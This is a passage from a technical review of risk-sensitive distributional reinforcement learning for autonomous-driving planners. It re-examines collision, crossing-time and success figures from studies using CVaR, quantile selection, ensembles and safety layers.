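Bernhard and colleagues designed the method to handle uncertainty about driver type. The runs with only aggressive drivers serve as a control because the type is known and the other cars follow a fixed rule. Even there, CVaR cut the collision rate from 2.10% to 1.18%, a reduction of 0.92 percentage points, compared with 0.98 points in mixed traffic. They conclude that risk assessment helps even when the spread of the learned return distribution reflects only flaws in training.

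A rough calculation with the paper's rewards supports that reading. In all-aggressive traffic, CVaR added 0.16 seconds to the average crossing, which lowers the return from a clean crossing by about 2 points. If crashes come two seconds into the turn, each one returns about 620 points less than a clean crossing, so preventing 92 crashes in 10,000 runs raises the mean return by nearly 6 points. The CVaR planner thus appears to achieve a higher mean return than the risk-neutral planner, which is supposed to maximise it. This could not happen if the risk-neutral policy were perfectly trained.

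In mixed traffic, the same calculation favours CVaR in every scenario except the platoon. There, the extra waiting lowers the average return by about 21 points and the avoided crashes raise it by about 7, so CVaR trades average return for safety, as a risk criterion is expected to do. In the other scenarios, it seems to have helped largely by protecting against the network's errors. This benefit is real but might shrink as training improves. It also depends on the network spreading out its estimates where it is wrong, which direct tests of the learned distributions could check.

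The study's statistical tests are sound but limited in scope. All planners faced the same starting situations, and Bernhard and colleagues compared collisions with McNemar's test, which uses only the runs where one planner crashed and the other did not. Both risk criteria, CVaR and Wang, differed significantly from the mean but not from each other. The lack of a significant difference between CVaR and Wang can only refer to collisions, because one planner always crossed in front of the platoon and the other never did.

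These tests account for random variation in the traffic but not between training runs, because Bernhard and colleagues report only one result per method, taken from its best training checkpoint. They also publish no results for values of α other than 0.7, which they chose by coarse tuning, so it is unclear how quickly collisions fall and waiting grows as α decreases.

Every simulated driver follows one of two deterministic rules, and the two types appear in the same proportions in training and testing. Real drivers include many intermediate types, and some change their minds midway. The proportions of each type at a particular junction are also not known in advance. Bernhard and colleagues left random driver behaviour and steering to later work.

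The experiment did not compare CVaR with a QR-DQN trained on a larger collision penalty. A larger penalty matched CVaR in the go-or-wait example, and it might have prevented as many crashes here without any risk criterion. The results show that CVaR improved a network that had already been trained, but not whether a designer who can retrain the network needs CVaR.

Design choices unrelated to risk can also have larger effects. In a preliminary test, Bernhard and colleagues compared six descriptions of the same traffic as input to a DQN agent. The only other car was always aggressive. Collision rates ranged from 1.4%, for relative positions and velocities together with the ego vehicle's own state, to 31.9%, for a description based on time to collision.

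### How large is 0.70%?

A collision rate of 0.70% means one crash in every 143 turns, compared with about one in 60 under plain QR-DQN. In the right-turn scenario with up to two cars, the rate with CVaR was still 1.64%, or one crash in 61 turns. Cruise reported one crash of the kind behind its 2022 recall in over 123,560 driverless left turns. At 0.70%, that many turns would produce about 865 crashes.

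The comparison with Cruise is unfair to the simulated planner. Each run starts the planner next to dense traffic, no other vehicle brakes for it in half of the runs, and it has no safety filter or emergency brake as a backup. The simulated rates are useful for ranking planners that face the same traffic, but they are not estimates of crash rates on roads.

The platoon scenario had no crashes in 10,000 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.03%, or one in 3,300 turns.

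The criterion allows some of the remaining crashes. In the go-or-wait example, a planner with α at 0.7 still goes when the crash probability is 2.5%. Lowering α would rule out more of these decisions, but the platoon scenario suggests that the ego vehicle would soon stop turning at all in heavy traffic.

### A low quantile in CARLA

In the same year, Mavrin and colleagues applied a risk criterion only at execution in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator with cars and pedestrians, as a side experiment in their work on exploration. The ego vehicle had to follow a predefined path to a goal in one of the simulator's towns, with the start and goal drawn from about 20 locations. It had seven actions, six of which combined a fixed steering angle with a fixed throttle setting. The reward was −1 for a collision or for driving in the opposite lane or on the sidewalk, and a very small positive amount for progress.

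Mavrin and colleagues trained QR-DQN with an exploration bonus that shrank over time, so the learned distributions came to describe roughly risk-neutral driving. They then ran 1,000 test episodes in which the network chose the action with the highest mean return, as usual, and 1,000 in which the same network chose the action with the highest 10% quantile of return (VaR at 0.1).

| Measure | Mean | 10% quantile |
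|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 98.66 km | 104.69 km |
| Distance between opposite-lane infractions | 1.35 km | 4.55 km |
| Distance between collisions with static objects | 3.54 km | no collisions |
| Distance between collisions with pedestrians | 16.41 km | 52.33 km |
| Distance between collisions with cars | 1.53 km | 0.70 km |
| Average impact, cars | 1,078.76 | 497.22 |
| Average impact, static objects | 509.81 | no collisions |
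| Average impact, pedestrians | 40.70 | 40.79 |

Neither version drove on the sidewalk. Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the low quantile made driving safer on almost every measure. The exception is the frequency of collisions with cars, which more than doubled, although the researchers stress that the average impact halved.

Converting the distances to counts makes the result look weaker. Choosing by the mean led to about 64 collisions with cars, 28 with static objects and 6 with pedestrians. Choosing by the 10% quantile led to about 150 with cars, none with static objects and 2 with pedestrians. Total collisions rose from about 1.0 to 1.45 per kilometre. Including opposite-lane infractions brings the totals to roughly 171 and 175, so the two rules nearly tie under the reward, which gives −1 for each infraction. The quantile rule's car collisions were milder but more frequent, and the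 summed impact with cars was about 705 per kilometre for the mean and 710 for the quantile. The paper gives no unit for impact. The pedestrian figures rest on eight collisions in total, too few to support a conclusion.

The choice of VaR may explain this pattern. At the 10% level, VaR is unaffected by any infraction with a probability below 10% and counts any more likely one as if it were certain. Whether the ego vehicle enters the opposite lane or hits a wall depends mostly on its own steering, so these infractions are often either very likely or very unlikely. A collision with another car depends on what the other driver does and may often have a probability below 10%, too low to affect VaR. Mavrin and colleagues did not test this explanation or try CVaR, which would have counted those less likely collisions. The ego vehicle may also have driven more slowly, causing other cars to run into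 it. They report neither speeds nor how often the car reached its goal, so the experiment does not show whether the extra caution made the car slower or less likely to arrive.

The episodes averaged only about 100 metres, and the results come from one trained network without significance tests. Both 2019 studies compare two selection rules on the same network, which isolates the effect of the rule. However, only Bernhard and colleagues' study shows a clear fall in collisions, and it covers a single type of junction.

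### Later tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, later tested the same idea in HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator in which the ego vehicle can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The QR-DQN had 50 quantiles per action, and the cautious versions chose the action with the highest average over its lowest 10% or 40% of quantiles, which is CVaR. They also used this rule to pick actions during training, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of adding the rule afterward. Toadere trained each agent five times on a three-lane highway and tested it for 1,000 episodes there and in four changed settings. The table gives the average percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, with standard errors over the five training runs.

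| Setting | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.4 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lanes (as in training) | 15.4 ± 3.2 | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 5.7 ± 1.7 |
| 4 lanes | 5.2 ± 1.5 | 2.7 ± 0.6 | 4.4 ± 1.9 |
| 6 lanes | 5.6 ± 1.7 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 6.6 ± 3.1 |
| Aggressive drivers | 25.0 ± 3.2 | 20.1 ± 2.4 | 13.0 ± 2.2 |
| Denser traffic | 86.8 ± 2.9 | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 84.6 ± 1.6 |

Setting α = 0.1 gave the clearest gains, cutting collisions by more than half on the training highway and by almost half among aggressive drivers. In the settings with more lanes, the differences are within about two standard errors and α = 0.1 did worse than α = 0.4, so a lower α is not reliably safer. With α = 0.1, the agent averages only five quantile estimates, so an error in any of them directly affects its decision.

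In denser traffic, more than 80% of episodes ended in a crash under every rule. An ordinary DQN crashed in 81.4% of episodes, slightly fewer than all three versions. A risk criterion can only use the estimates that the network provides, and this traffic was 50% denser than in training. If the lowest quantiles were about equally bad for every action, CVaR would have had little basis for preferring one.

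Toadere's standard errors imply that individual training runs of plain QR-DQN differed from each other by about seven percentage points on the training highway. The task is different from Bernhard and colleagues' intersection, but such chance variation between runs makes a one-point gain from a single set of networks less convincing.

Several other driving studies apply the risk criterion during training as well as when choosing actions. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro, 2021) uses the lowest quantile in both the training target and action selection. On a simulated curve with a blocked view, its version of QR-DQN cut collisions from 20.3% to 14.5%, but average speed fell from 8.0 to 2.3 m/s. A hand-written planner that allowed for the blocked view had no collisions at 7.3 m/s. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe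 and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Li and colleagues, 2021) trains the network with CVaR under many different risk levels, though the operator still sets α at execution.

In a later doctoral dissertation, *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernhard (2022) replaced the learned distribution's risk level with a limit that an operator can state directly. The operator sets the maximum percentage of time during which the car may violate its safety envelope, the space it must keep clear to be able to avoid a crash. The limit allows some violation because human drivers in dense, slow traffic often violate their envelopes, and a car that never did so would brake abruptly and disrupt the traffic around it. The planner simulates many possible continuations of the current scene under different hypotheses about the other drivers, then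 chooses actions that respect the limit. An observer can check this limit by measuring how long the car violates its envelope, whereas α = 0.7 does not correspond to any particular crash rate.

In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods typically train with a fixed or randomly drawn CVaR level α, then adjust it during deployment with hand-tuned settings or sensor signals. They see a mismatch between the risk preferences an agent meets in training and those it has to follow afterwards. Their agent instead trains on a wide range of quantile weightings and, at deployment, optimises against the worst of them.

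## Simulated driving with adjustable risk levels

If a planner applies its risk criterion only after training, it scores each action as if risk-neutral driving will follow. Including the risk level α in training avoids this, because the network learns what happens when the vehicle stays cautious, and an operator can still set the level at run time. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) tested this approach on a left turn and a highway merge in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. They argue against applying the risk criterion only at execution because later actions can undo the effect of any single action, so different actions in the same state have similar return distributions. However, Bernhard and colleagues' planner did find usable differences between accelerations lasting 0.2 seconds, so the objection seems to be a matter of degree.

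### A normal distribution with α as an input

Tang and colleagues use an actor and a critic to control the ego vehicle's acceleration. The critic assumes that the return follows a normal distribution and outputs its mean Q and variance Υ. The variance has its own Bellman equation. If the state and action determine the reward, it simplifies to

Υ(s,a) = γ²(E[Υ(s′,a′)] + Var[Q(s′,a′)])

Here E[Υ(s′,a′)] is the average uncertainty remaining at the next step, and Var[Q(s′,a′)] is how much the mean return varies across possible next states. In one simulated left turn, the critic's standard deviation rose as the ego vehicle approached, peaked while it was in the path of oncoming traffic, and fell once it was through.

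With σ for the square root of Υ, the CVaR of a normal distribution has a closed form:

CVaR = Q − σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a share α of the curve below it. The factor that multiplies σ is 0 at α = 1, about 0.5 at 0.7, 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.4 at 0.02. The closed form avoids sampling, which would be expensive because training computes the score for every recorded step at many values of α. (The paper prints the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α). That would range only from 0.29 to 0.80 and leave no setting risk-neutral, so it is probably a misprint.)

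Both networks take α as an input. During training, α is drawn at random between 0.01 and 1 at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The distribution for α = 0.1 therefore describes the returns of a vehicle that keeps α at 0.1 for the rest of the drive.

Tang and colleagues also prove a formula for the gradient used to improve the actor, but the proof assumes that the policy and the traffic are deterministic. Under those assumptions the return has no spread, so CVaR equals the mean. The proof does not cover their driving tests, because the other cars in them behave randomly.

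### Why a bell curve fits crashes poorly

In the go-or-wait example, going returns 80 with 97% probability and −1,000 otherwise, for a mean of 47.6 and a standard deviation of 184. A Gaussian critic like DSAC's would give the wrong CVaR even if it learned both the mean and the standard deviation perfectly.

| α | True CVaR of going | CVaR from the normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
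| 0.7 | 33.7 | −44 |
| 0.1 | −244 | −276 |
| 0.03 | −1,000 | −370 |
| 0.01 | −1,000 | −443 |

The formula undervalues going at mild settings, but overvalues it by hundreds of points once the tail contains only crashes. A bell curve spreads the crash risk smoothly over returns such as −100 and −200, which never occur in the example.

The formula can also change the decision. The standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the crash probability, so making a crash a hundred times less likely cuts σ only tenfold. With α at 0.1, the vehicle goes under true CVaR once the crash probability is below 0.37%, but under the normal formula only once it is below about 0.04%. Like the mean-plus-variance criterion, the formula can reject an action that is never worse than the alternative. Suppose waiting returns 40, while an action returns 100 one time in twenty and 40 otherwise. At the same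 α, the formula scores the action at 20, so the planner waits.

Tang and colleagues defend the normal curve on two grounds. The collision penalty limits how low the return can go, so there is no long tail of unlimited losses that the curve would miss. Each curve also describes only one action in one state, so the returns from a state as a whole can still have several peaks. Neither point addresses the example, where a single action leads to two separate clusters of outcomes. Tang and colleagues suggest mixtures of distributions as future work.

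### What caution cost in a turn and a merge

In Tang and colleagues' two-dimensional simulator, each of the other cars randomly yields to the ego vehicle, ignores it or speeds up when the two come close. The policy receives −50 for a collision, 0 for failing to complete the manoeuvre within 30 seconds, and a reward that shrinks with time for completing it. In traffic similar to that used in training, the policy completed every run without a collision at α = 0.3 or lower, in both the turn and the merge.

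They then made the traffic harder than in training by raising the other cars' top speed by up to 15 m/s and adding cars more often. The table gives the range over six such changes, with 100 runs for each. The baselines are DDPG, the standard actor-critic method that theirs extends; PPO, another standard method that maximises the mean return; and C51 and D4PG, which learn return distributions but act on the mean.

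| Policy | Left turn: collisions | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–3% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| PPO | 15–49% | 24–40% | 59–76% |
| C51 | 4–14% | 5–9% | 91–95% |
| D4PG | 1–5% | 8–14% | 86–92% |

The risk criterion clearly succeeds in the left turn. Every run that did not crash finished the turn, and no run crashed at α = 0.3 or lower. Tang and colleagues conclude that the cautious policies stay safe while keeping the success rate high, but the merge results contradict this. At α = 0.1 or lower, at least 89% of runs ended with neither a collision nor a completed merge. On a real ramp, a car that behaved this way would block everyone behind it. DDPG, which has no risk criterion, completed nearly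 every merge but had a few collisions.

The reward helps explain the stalling. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a merge that takes ten seconds earns about 15, and never merging earns 0. Ignoring discounting, merging has a higher true CVaR than never merging at α = 0.02 only if the crash probability is below 0.5%, while at α = 0.6 the crash probability can be up to 14%. At α = 0.02, a little extra uncertainty about unfamiliar traffic is therefore enough to keep the vehicle from merging.

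Comparing α = 0.02 with α = 1 exaggerates the benefit of the risk criterion, because α = 1 is a poor baseline. It maximises the mean return, as DDPG does, but it crashed in 15% of left turns in the training traffic, while DDPG crashed in none. This may be because a single network trained for every α performs badly at some of them.

Tang and colleagues also tried raising the collision penalty from 50 to 1,000 instead of using CVaR, but the resulting policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a larger penalty with CVaR, though an informal one. It is weaker evidence for CVaR than it appears, because α = 0.02 can give a crash up to fifty times its normal weight and led to the same failure to attempt the manoeuvre in the merge.

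Finally, they tested the trained policies in CARLA without further training. In the left turn, collisions fell from 42% at α = 1 to 24% at 0.5 and none at 0.2. In the merge, collisions fell from 24% to 4% and then 2% at the same settings. The share of completed merges was highest at α = 0.5, at 89%, compared with 76% at α = 1 and 83% at 0.2.

### Emergency interventions at blocked intersections

In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) argue that real return distributions have several peaks, so they replace the normal distribution with IQN, which can represent any shape. They train on intersections and merges where obstacles hide part of the crossing road. Like Tang and colleagues, they draw α at random for each training episode. However, they apply α to the network's output instead of giving it to the network as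 an input, so the same learned distribution is used for every risk level.

Every 0.3 seconds the policy proposes a change in acceleration, and a safety layer checks it against worst-case assumptions: a car may be driving at top speed just out of sight; any visible car may be closer and faster than measured, by three standard deviations of sensor error, and may be accelerating; and the car ahead may brake hard. If the ego vehicle could still stop before the conflict zone or clear it in time, the layer lets the action through. Otherwise it imposes an emergency manoeuvre. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 whenever the layer intervenes, which also ends the training episode. The lower tail of the return distribution therefore represents interventions rather than crashes.

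The layer prevented collisions under every policy in the 30 test scenarios. The choice of α affects comfort and speed. Kamran and colleagues report an interference cost rather than a count of interventions. It is the squared jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of all emergency commands, summed over each crossing and averaged across crossings. Emergency jerk is limited to 5 m/s³, so a cost of 25 corresponds to one full-strength emergency command per crossing. The table gives average crossing time and interference cost. The rule-based policy picks the fastest action that the layer allows.

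| Policy | Exact sensing, 30% of drivers yield | Noisy sensing, 30% yield | Noisy sensing, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 s, 25.0 | 8.8 s, 43.1 | 9.9 s, 33.3 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.7 s, 10.0 | 11.1 s, 25.5 | 12.2 s, 18.8 |
| DQN | 20.0 s, 10.8 | 21.4 s, 14.2 | 21.3 s, 20.1 |
| Rule-based | 7.7 s, 83.6 | 7.8 s, 92.3 | 7.7 s, 103.1 |

Moving from the fastest to the most comfortable α added about two seconds to a crossing and cut the interference cost by 41% to 60%. This is a much better trade-off than in Tang and colleagues' merge, probably because the safety layer had already removed the crashes and α only had to reduce discomfort. Lowering α also reduced the interference cost when Kamran and colleagues raised the sensor noise above its training level. Kamran and colleagues chose these values of α in hindsight, by trying ten on the test scenarios and reporting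 the best one for each measure.

DQN took at least 1.7 times as long as either IQN setting in the table, which is odd because it is risk-neutral and learned from the same reward. It should therefore resemble IQN at α = 1, and IQN got faster as α rose. As in Bernhard and colleagues' experiment, much of the gap between DQN and the distributional planner must have a cause other than risk sensitivity.

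### Ranking the objectives

A single α applies to everything in the reward, so a cautious setting guards against delay and discomfort as well as crashes. Pr-IQN, a planner by Abouelazm and colleagues, instead learns a separate return distribution for each of five objectives and ranks them: safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk (keeping clear of others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The ranking is a *preorder*, so a designer may also leave two objectives unranked relative to each other.

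At each decision, Pr-IQN drops any available action that another beats on safety by more than a set tolerance. It then filters the remaining actions the same way on risk, and continues down the list to comfort. A lower-priority objective can only separate actions that the higher ones left tied. Without the tolerance, a negligible gain in clearance would outrank a large gain in progress, and the car might never move. In training, the next action in each objective's target comes from the same reduced set.

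To compare two actions on one objective, the planner puts all the quantile estimates on a common scale. It then builds an ideal distribution from the best value that any action achieves at each quantile level, and measures each action's average distance from it:

gap(a) = average over τ of [ideal(τ) − Z_τ(a)]

Abouelazm and colleagues present this as a comparison of whole distributions that a single statistic such as CVaR would throw away. The algebra suggests otherwise. The ideal is never below any action's quantile, so the gap is the mean of the ideal minus the mean of the action, and

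gap(a′) − gap(a) = mean of Z(a) − mean of Z(a′)

The description implies that the rescaling uses one mean and one standard deviation per objective. If so, the rule compares actions by their mean returns, and the spread of the distributions affects only the tolerance, because a given difference between two actions counts for less when the estimates are widely spread. Pr-IQN would then be risk-neutral about each objective, and its caution would come from putting safety first.

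The tests took place in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights, on three layouts that the agents had not seen in training. Traffic density is the number of other vehicles as a share of the maximum. The table gives collision and success rates, averaged over three training runs with three evaluations each.

| Planner | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, one weighted reward | 24.8%, 73.7% | 47.2%, 51.3% | 53.8%, 43.4% |
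| Ensemble of IQNs, one weighted reward | 27.2%, 70.4% | 45.1%, 53.2% | 48.5%, 49.8% |
| Pr-IQN | 17.5%, 81.6% | 31.4%, 67.9% | 35.3%, 63.7% |
| Pr-IQN, ranking only at execution | 13.6%, 81.6% | 27.7%, 64.6% | 33.5%, 61.2% |
| Pr-IQN, comparing by CVaR | 44.8%, 51.8% | 69.2%, 27.5% | 73.8%, 22.4% |

Ranking the objectives cut collisions by about a third and increased average route progress, which rose from 56% to 69% in the densest traffic. Applying the ranking only at execution gave slightly fewer collisions than also applying it in training, though the differences were within the variation between runs. All the planners still crashed far too often for use on public roads.

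Comparing actions by CVaR did much worse, even worse than plain IQN. The CVaR version used a looser tolerance than the two rows above it, but the standard comparison with that same tolerance still had collision rates of only 21.7%, 40.3% and 51.2%. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the loss of distributional structure. If their own rule amounts to comparing means, noise is a more likely explanation. CVaR depends on a few low quantiles, which are the hardest to learn, and the planner considers safety first, so one bad safety estimate can eliminate a good action.

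### Scoring whole trajectories

Some planners generate complete trajectories and apply the risk criterion to them. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible sequence of future states remains. At each step, a separate critic predicts return quantiles for the partly denoised plan, and the planner shifts the plan in the direction that raises its CVaR. Changing α changes only this shift, so it requires no retraining. Because the critic learns from complete returns in a fixed dataset, without Bellman updates, its distributions reflect how the recorded runs continued, not how a cautious planner would continue.

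Gong cites autonomous driving as a motivation, but *RS-Diffuser* has no driving tests. The experiments use simulated walking robots, plus a point mass and a four-legged robot that must reach a goal near a hazardous area. None of these tasks includes other road users who react. The risk setting works as intended on these tasks. On one locomotion task, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 raised the mean return from 408 to 452 and lowered the average of the worst tenth of runs from 305 to 271. The four-legged robot spent 269 time steps in the hazardous area, compared with 292 for the best earlier method.

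Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, supply driving evidence for the general idea, with a simpler method. An existing planner called DrivoR proposes 64 trajectories from camera images. RiSE-Drive imagines four ways in which the scene could develop for each one, predicts ten quantiles of the outcome, and picks the trajectory with the highest score:

score = ½ · mean + ½ · CVaR − 0.1 · (standard deviation across the four futures)

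It fixes α at 0.2, so CVaR is the average of the two lowest quantiles. Training provides only four outcomes per trajectory, so the worst fifth is in practice the single worst outcome.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which the other vehicles do not react, the overall score rose from DrivoR's 93.1 to 94.2. The component for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5, while progress fell from 89.1 to 88.7. On HUGSIM, where the car's actions affect what happens next, the driving score rose from 35.7 to 39.5. Average route completion hardly changed, although it fell from 80.9 to 76.5 in the easy scenarios. Caution therefore reduced progress only slightly overall, but it also contributed little to the gains. When Zhao and colleagues added the components one at a time, switching from ranking by the mean to the risk-sensitive score accounted for only the last 0.3 points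 on NAVSIM, and for 0.7 of the 3.0 points gained on a harder version of the benchmark. Most of the improvement came from generating several possible futures and predicting their consequences.

### Varying the weight on every quantile

Zhang and colleagues object to using α to control risk because changing it only moves the cut-off below which every quantile counts equally. They also object that a network that sees one fixed α per episode is not trained to change its level of caution partway through. At each training decision, their preference-augmented IQN draws random weights over all the quantile levels and uses them to pick the action, so some decisions give more weight to the worst outcomes and others to the best.

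The randomness fades quickly. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, the weights are about 90% uniform by training step 50,000 and 99% uniform by step 500,000. They prove that the effect on the learned values vanishes, leaving only the error from using finitely many quantiles. The random weights therefore act as a form of exploration, and the network ends up with the return distributions of a nearly risk-neutral policy. At run time, the method is closer to execution-only selection than its description suggests.

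When the vehicle acts, the planner looks for the weighting that makes each action look worst, within a set distance ρ of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The worst weights have the form

weight on a quantile ∝ exp(−λ · return at that quantile)

where the planner adjusts λ until the divergence equals ρ. The search takes about 12 milliseconds. The lowest mean over a fixed set of distributions is exactly how a coherent risk measure works, so this is one more such measure, with ρ in the role of α. In the go-or-wait example, ρ = 0.005 raises the effective crash probability from 3% to about 4.9%, which is slightly more cautious than CVaR at α = 0.7.

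The main illustrated task simulates an unmanned surface vessel that uses short-range sonar to steer around obstacles through currents it cannot sense. The other task simulates an indoor drone with four distance sensors. Neither experiment involves a road vehicle. In the hardest boat setting, with 150 layouts, ordinary IQN reached the goal in 73.3% of runs at α = 1 but only 17.3% at α = 0.25, where it mostly collided or left the area. Training with random weights raised the success rate at α = 1 to 82.7%, and the worst-case rule raised it to 86.7%, a further gain of six runs.

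### Fixed, sampled, sensor-driven and worst-case settings

The same experiments compare several ways of choosing the risk level α at run time. One baseline lowers α as the boat or drone approaches an obstacle. Another, from work on a small drone that adjusts its own risk level, sets α from the spread of the lower tail of the learned distribution. The table gives success rates in the hardest boat setting and for the drone, and "new" marks networks that had random weights in training.

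| Setting at run time | Boat, IQN | Boat, new | Drone, IQN | Drone, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed α | 73.3% | 82.7% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| α from distance to obstacles | 74.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 75.7% |
| α from spread of the lower tail | 65.3% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 84.0% |
| Worst-case weighting | – | 86.7% | – | 84.3% |

The best fixed α matched or beat both adaptive rules in every column except the first, where the difference is a single run. This comparison favors the fixed setting, because an operator does not know the best α beforehand. It was 1 for the boat and 0.5 for the drone with ordinary IQN. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best level shifts unpredictably with conditions. In their first example, a small grid world where wind can push an agent into lava, the best α was 0.5, 0.1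 or 0.9 depending on the wind. But they ran each setting only 100 times, and the failure rates of ten equally good policies would vary by chance about as much as the rates they report. Their walking robots are better evidence, since a low fixed α beat a high one on the first robot and lost to it on the second.

Randomly sampling the risk level during training, as in Tang's and Kamran's work, produces a range of policies from one training run and leaves the operator to choose the level. Ordinary IQN on the drone was trained this way, with a new α for each episode, and it gained 14 points from the random weights. A network that takes α as an input learns what follows if α stays the same, so it remains unclear what happens when the level changes during a drive.

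Sensor-driven rules set the risk level without an operator, but they work only if the sensors detect the danger. The boat's sonar cannot detect currents, and a car's sensors cannot measure the distance to a vehicle hidden behind a building. Schubert and colleagues use unfamiliarity as the signal instead. They train a network to imitate a fixed random one, so that its error u is large in states unlike those in training, and set α = exp(−u). After rescaling, a state with average error gets an α of about 0.37, and one with twice that error gets 0.14. This beat every fixed level by at least 14% on a simulated four-legged robot, but barely helped on a one-legged one. *DRL-ORA* (2023) similarly ties the level to epistemic uncertainty, and *DiffCVaR* (2026) applies learned risk adaptation inside a safety filter. A drawback of rules based on unfamiliarity is that they rely most on the lowest quantiles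 in the states where the network has had the least data to learn them.

The worst-case rule needs no signal and was the best setting for the boat, but someone still has to choose how cautious it should be. Zhang and colleagues chose ρ on separate validation scenarios and then kept it fixed, at 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone. In the go-or-wait example, a ρ of 0.0001 would raise a 3% crash probability only to about 3.2%, which is almost risk-neutral. That may be why the worst-case rule gained so little for the drone. It also collided more often than the distance-based rule on the same network, in 7.0% of runs against 5.2%, although it reached the goal more often.

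## Combining tail risk with model uncertainty and safety filters

A single network does not indicate how accurate its return distribution is, so its lowest quantiles in unfamiliar traffic may look harmless only because training included no similar crash. Lowering α does not help, because it averages a smaller share of the same estimates.

A learned return distribution does not show how much data supports it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates this with a fair coin. A learner that estimates the chance of heads becomes more certain that it is one half as the flips accumulate. Distributional reinforcement learning learns the distribution of outcomes, half heads and half tails, and its target is the same after two flips as after two thousand. Similarly, a critic that has seen 3 crashes in 100 crossings and one that has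 seen 3,000 in 100,000 can both output a 3% chance of a crash, although the estimate from 100 crossings could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why an ensemble needs random priors

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random samples of the data. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful, so the spread of their predictions serves as the estimate.

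Resampling the data is not enough, because if no recorded drive contains a crash, no sample of those drives does either. Osband and colleagues point out that in an environment without rewards, every ensemble member may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states it has never visited. They therefore add a second network with fixed random weights to each member, and train the first network so that the sum of the two fits the data. Where there are no data, training does not cancel the random network's output, so the members disagree. This procedure gives the exact Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but the support for using it with deep networks comes from experiments.

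Dropout, which takes less compute, switches off random parts of a single network. Osband and colleagues proved that the spread of its predictions does not change if every training example appears twice, so the spread cannot measure how much evidence the network was trained on.

Disagreement among ensemble members indicates that a situation is unfamiliar, not necessarily that it is dangerous. The random networks raise predictions as often as they lower them, so using the ensemble's average does not make a planner more cautious in unfamiliar situations. The planner needs a separate rule for using the disagreement.

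### Two limits and a backup policy

Hoel and colleagues combined an ensemble with learned distributions in their Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN). Ten IQN networks, each with its own random prior, learn from memories that each keep about half of the recorded steps. With k numbering the networks and τ the quantile levels, the two uncertainties are

aleatoric = Var over τ of (average over k of Z)

epistemic = Var over k of (average over τ of Z)

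The planner takes the action with the highest mean return unless either variance exceeds a limit. If one does, the planner switches to a backup policy, which stops the truck before the intersection if it still can. Otherwise, the backup policy follows the network's recommendation, because stopping could leave the truck standing in the intersection.

Hoel and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested it on 1,000 runs in dense traffic with a partly blocked view. The table shows some of their results, with the limits expressed as standard deviations of the return.

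| Agent | Setting | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN | α = 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN | trained with α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| IQN | trained with α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| IQN | α = 1, aleatoric limit 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| EQN | no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | aleatoric limit 1.5, epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
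| EQN | aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Training with CVaR and limiting the variance both reduced collisions but slowed the crossing. At a collision rate of 0.2%, the truck crossed about six seconds faster with the variance limit than with CVaR, and an operator can change the limit without retraining. However, the limit only works where a sensible backup exists, and it can reject an action because some of its possible outcomes are unusually good. In the sparse-traffic test, the risk-neutral truck crashed in 10.8% of runs and took 15.8 seconds to cross. When trained with CVaR at α = 0.5, the truck slowed down at the blocked view, crashed in 0.1% of runs and took 24.0 seconds.

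In dense traffic, the epistemic limit removed the last 0.3% of collisions and added 1.7 seconds to the crossing time. Because this traffic matched the training traffic, the limit probably caught situations that were rare in training. It matters more when the crossing cars drive faster than any in training. In the test with speeding cars described earlier, a strict enough limit kept collisions close to zero, but more runs timed out. In one run with a car approaching at 23 m/s, the agent without the limit drove out and crashed, while the agent with the limit avoided the collision.

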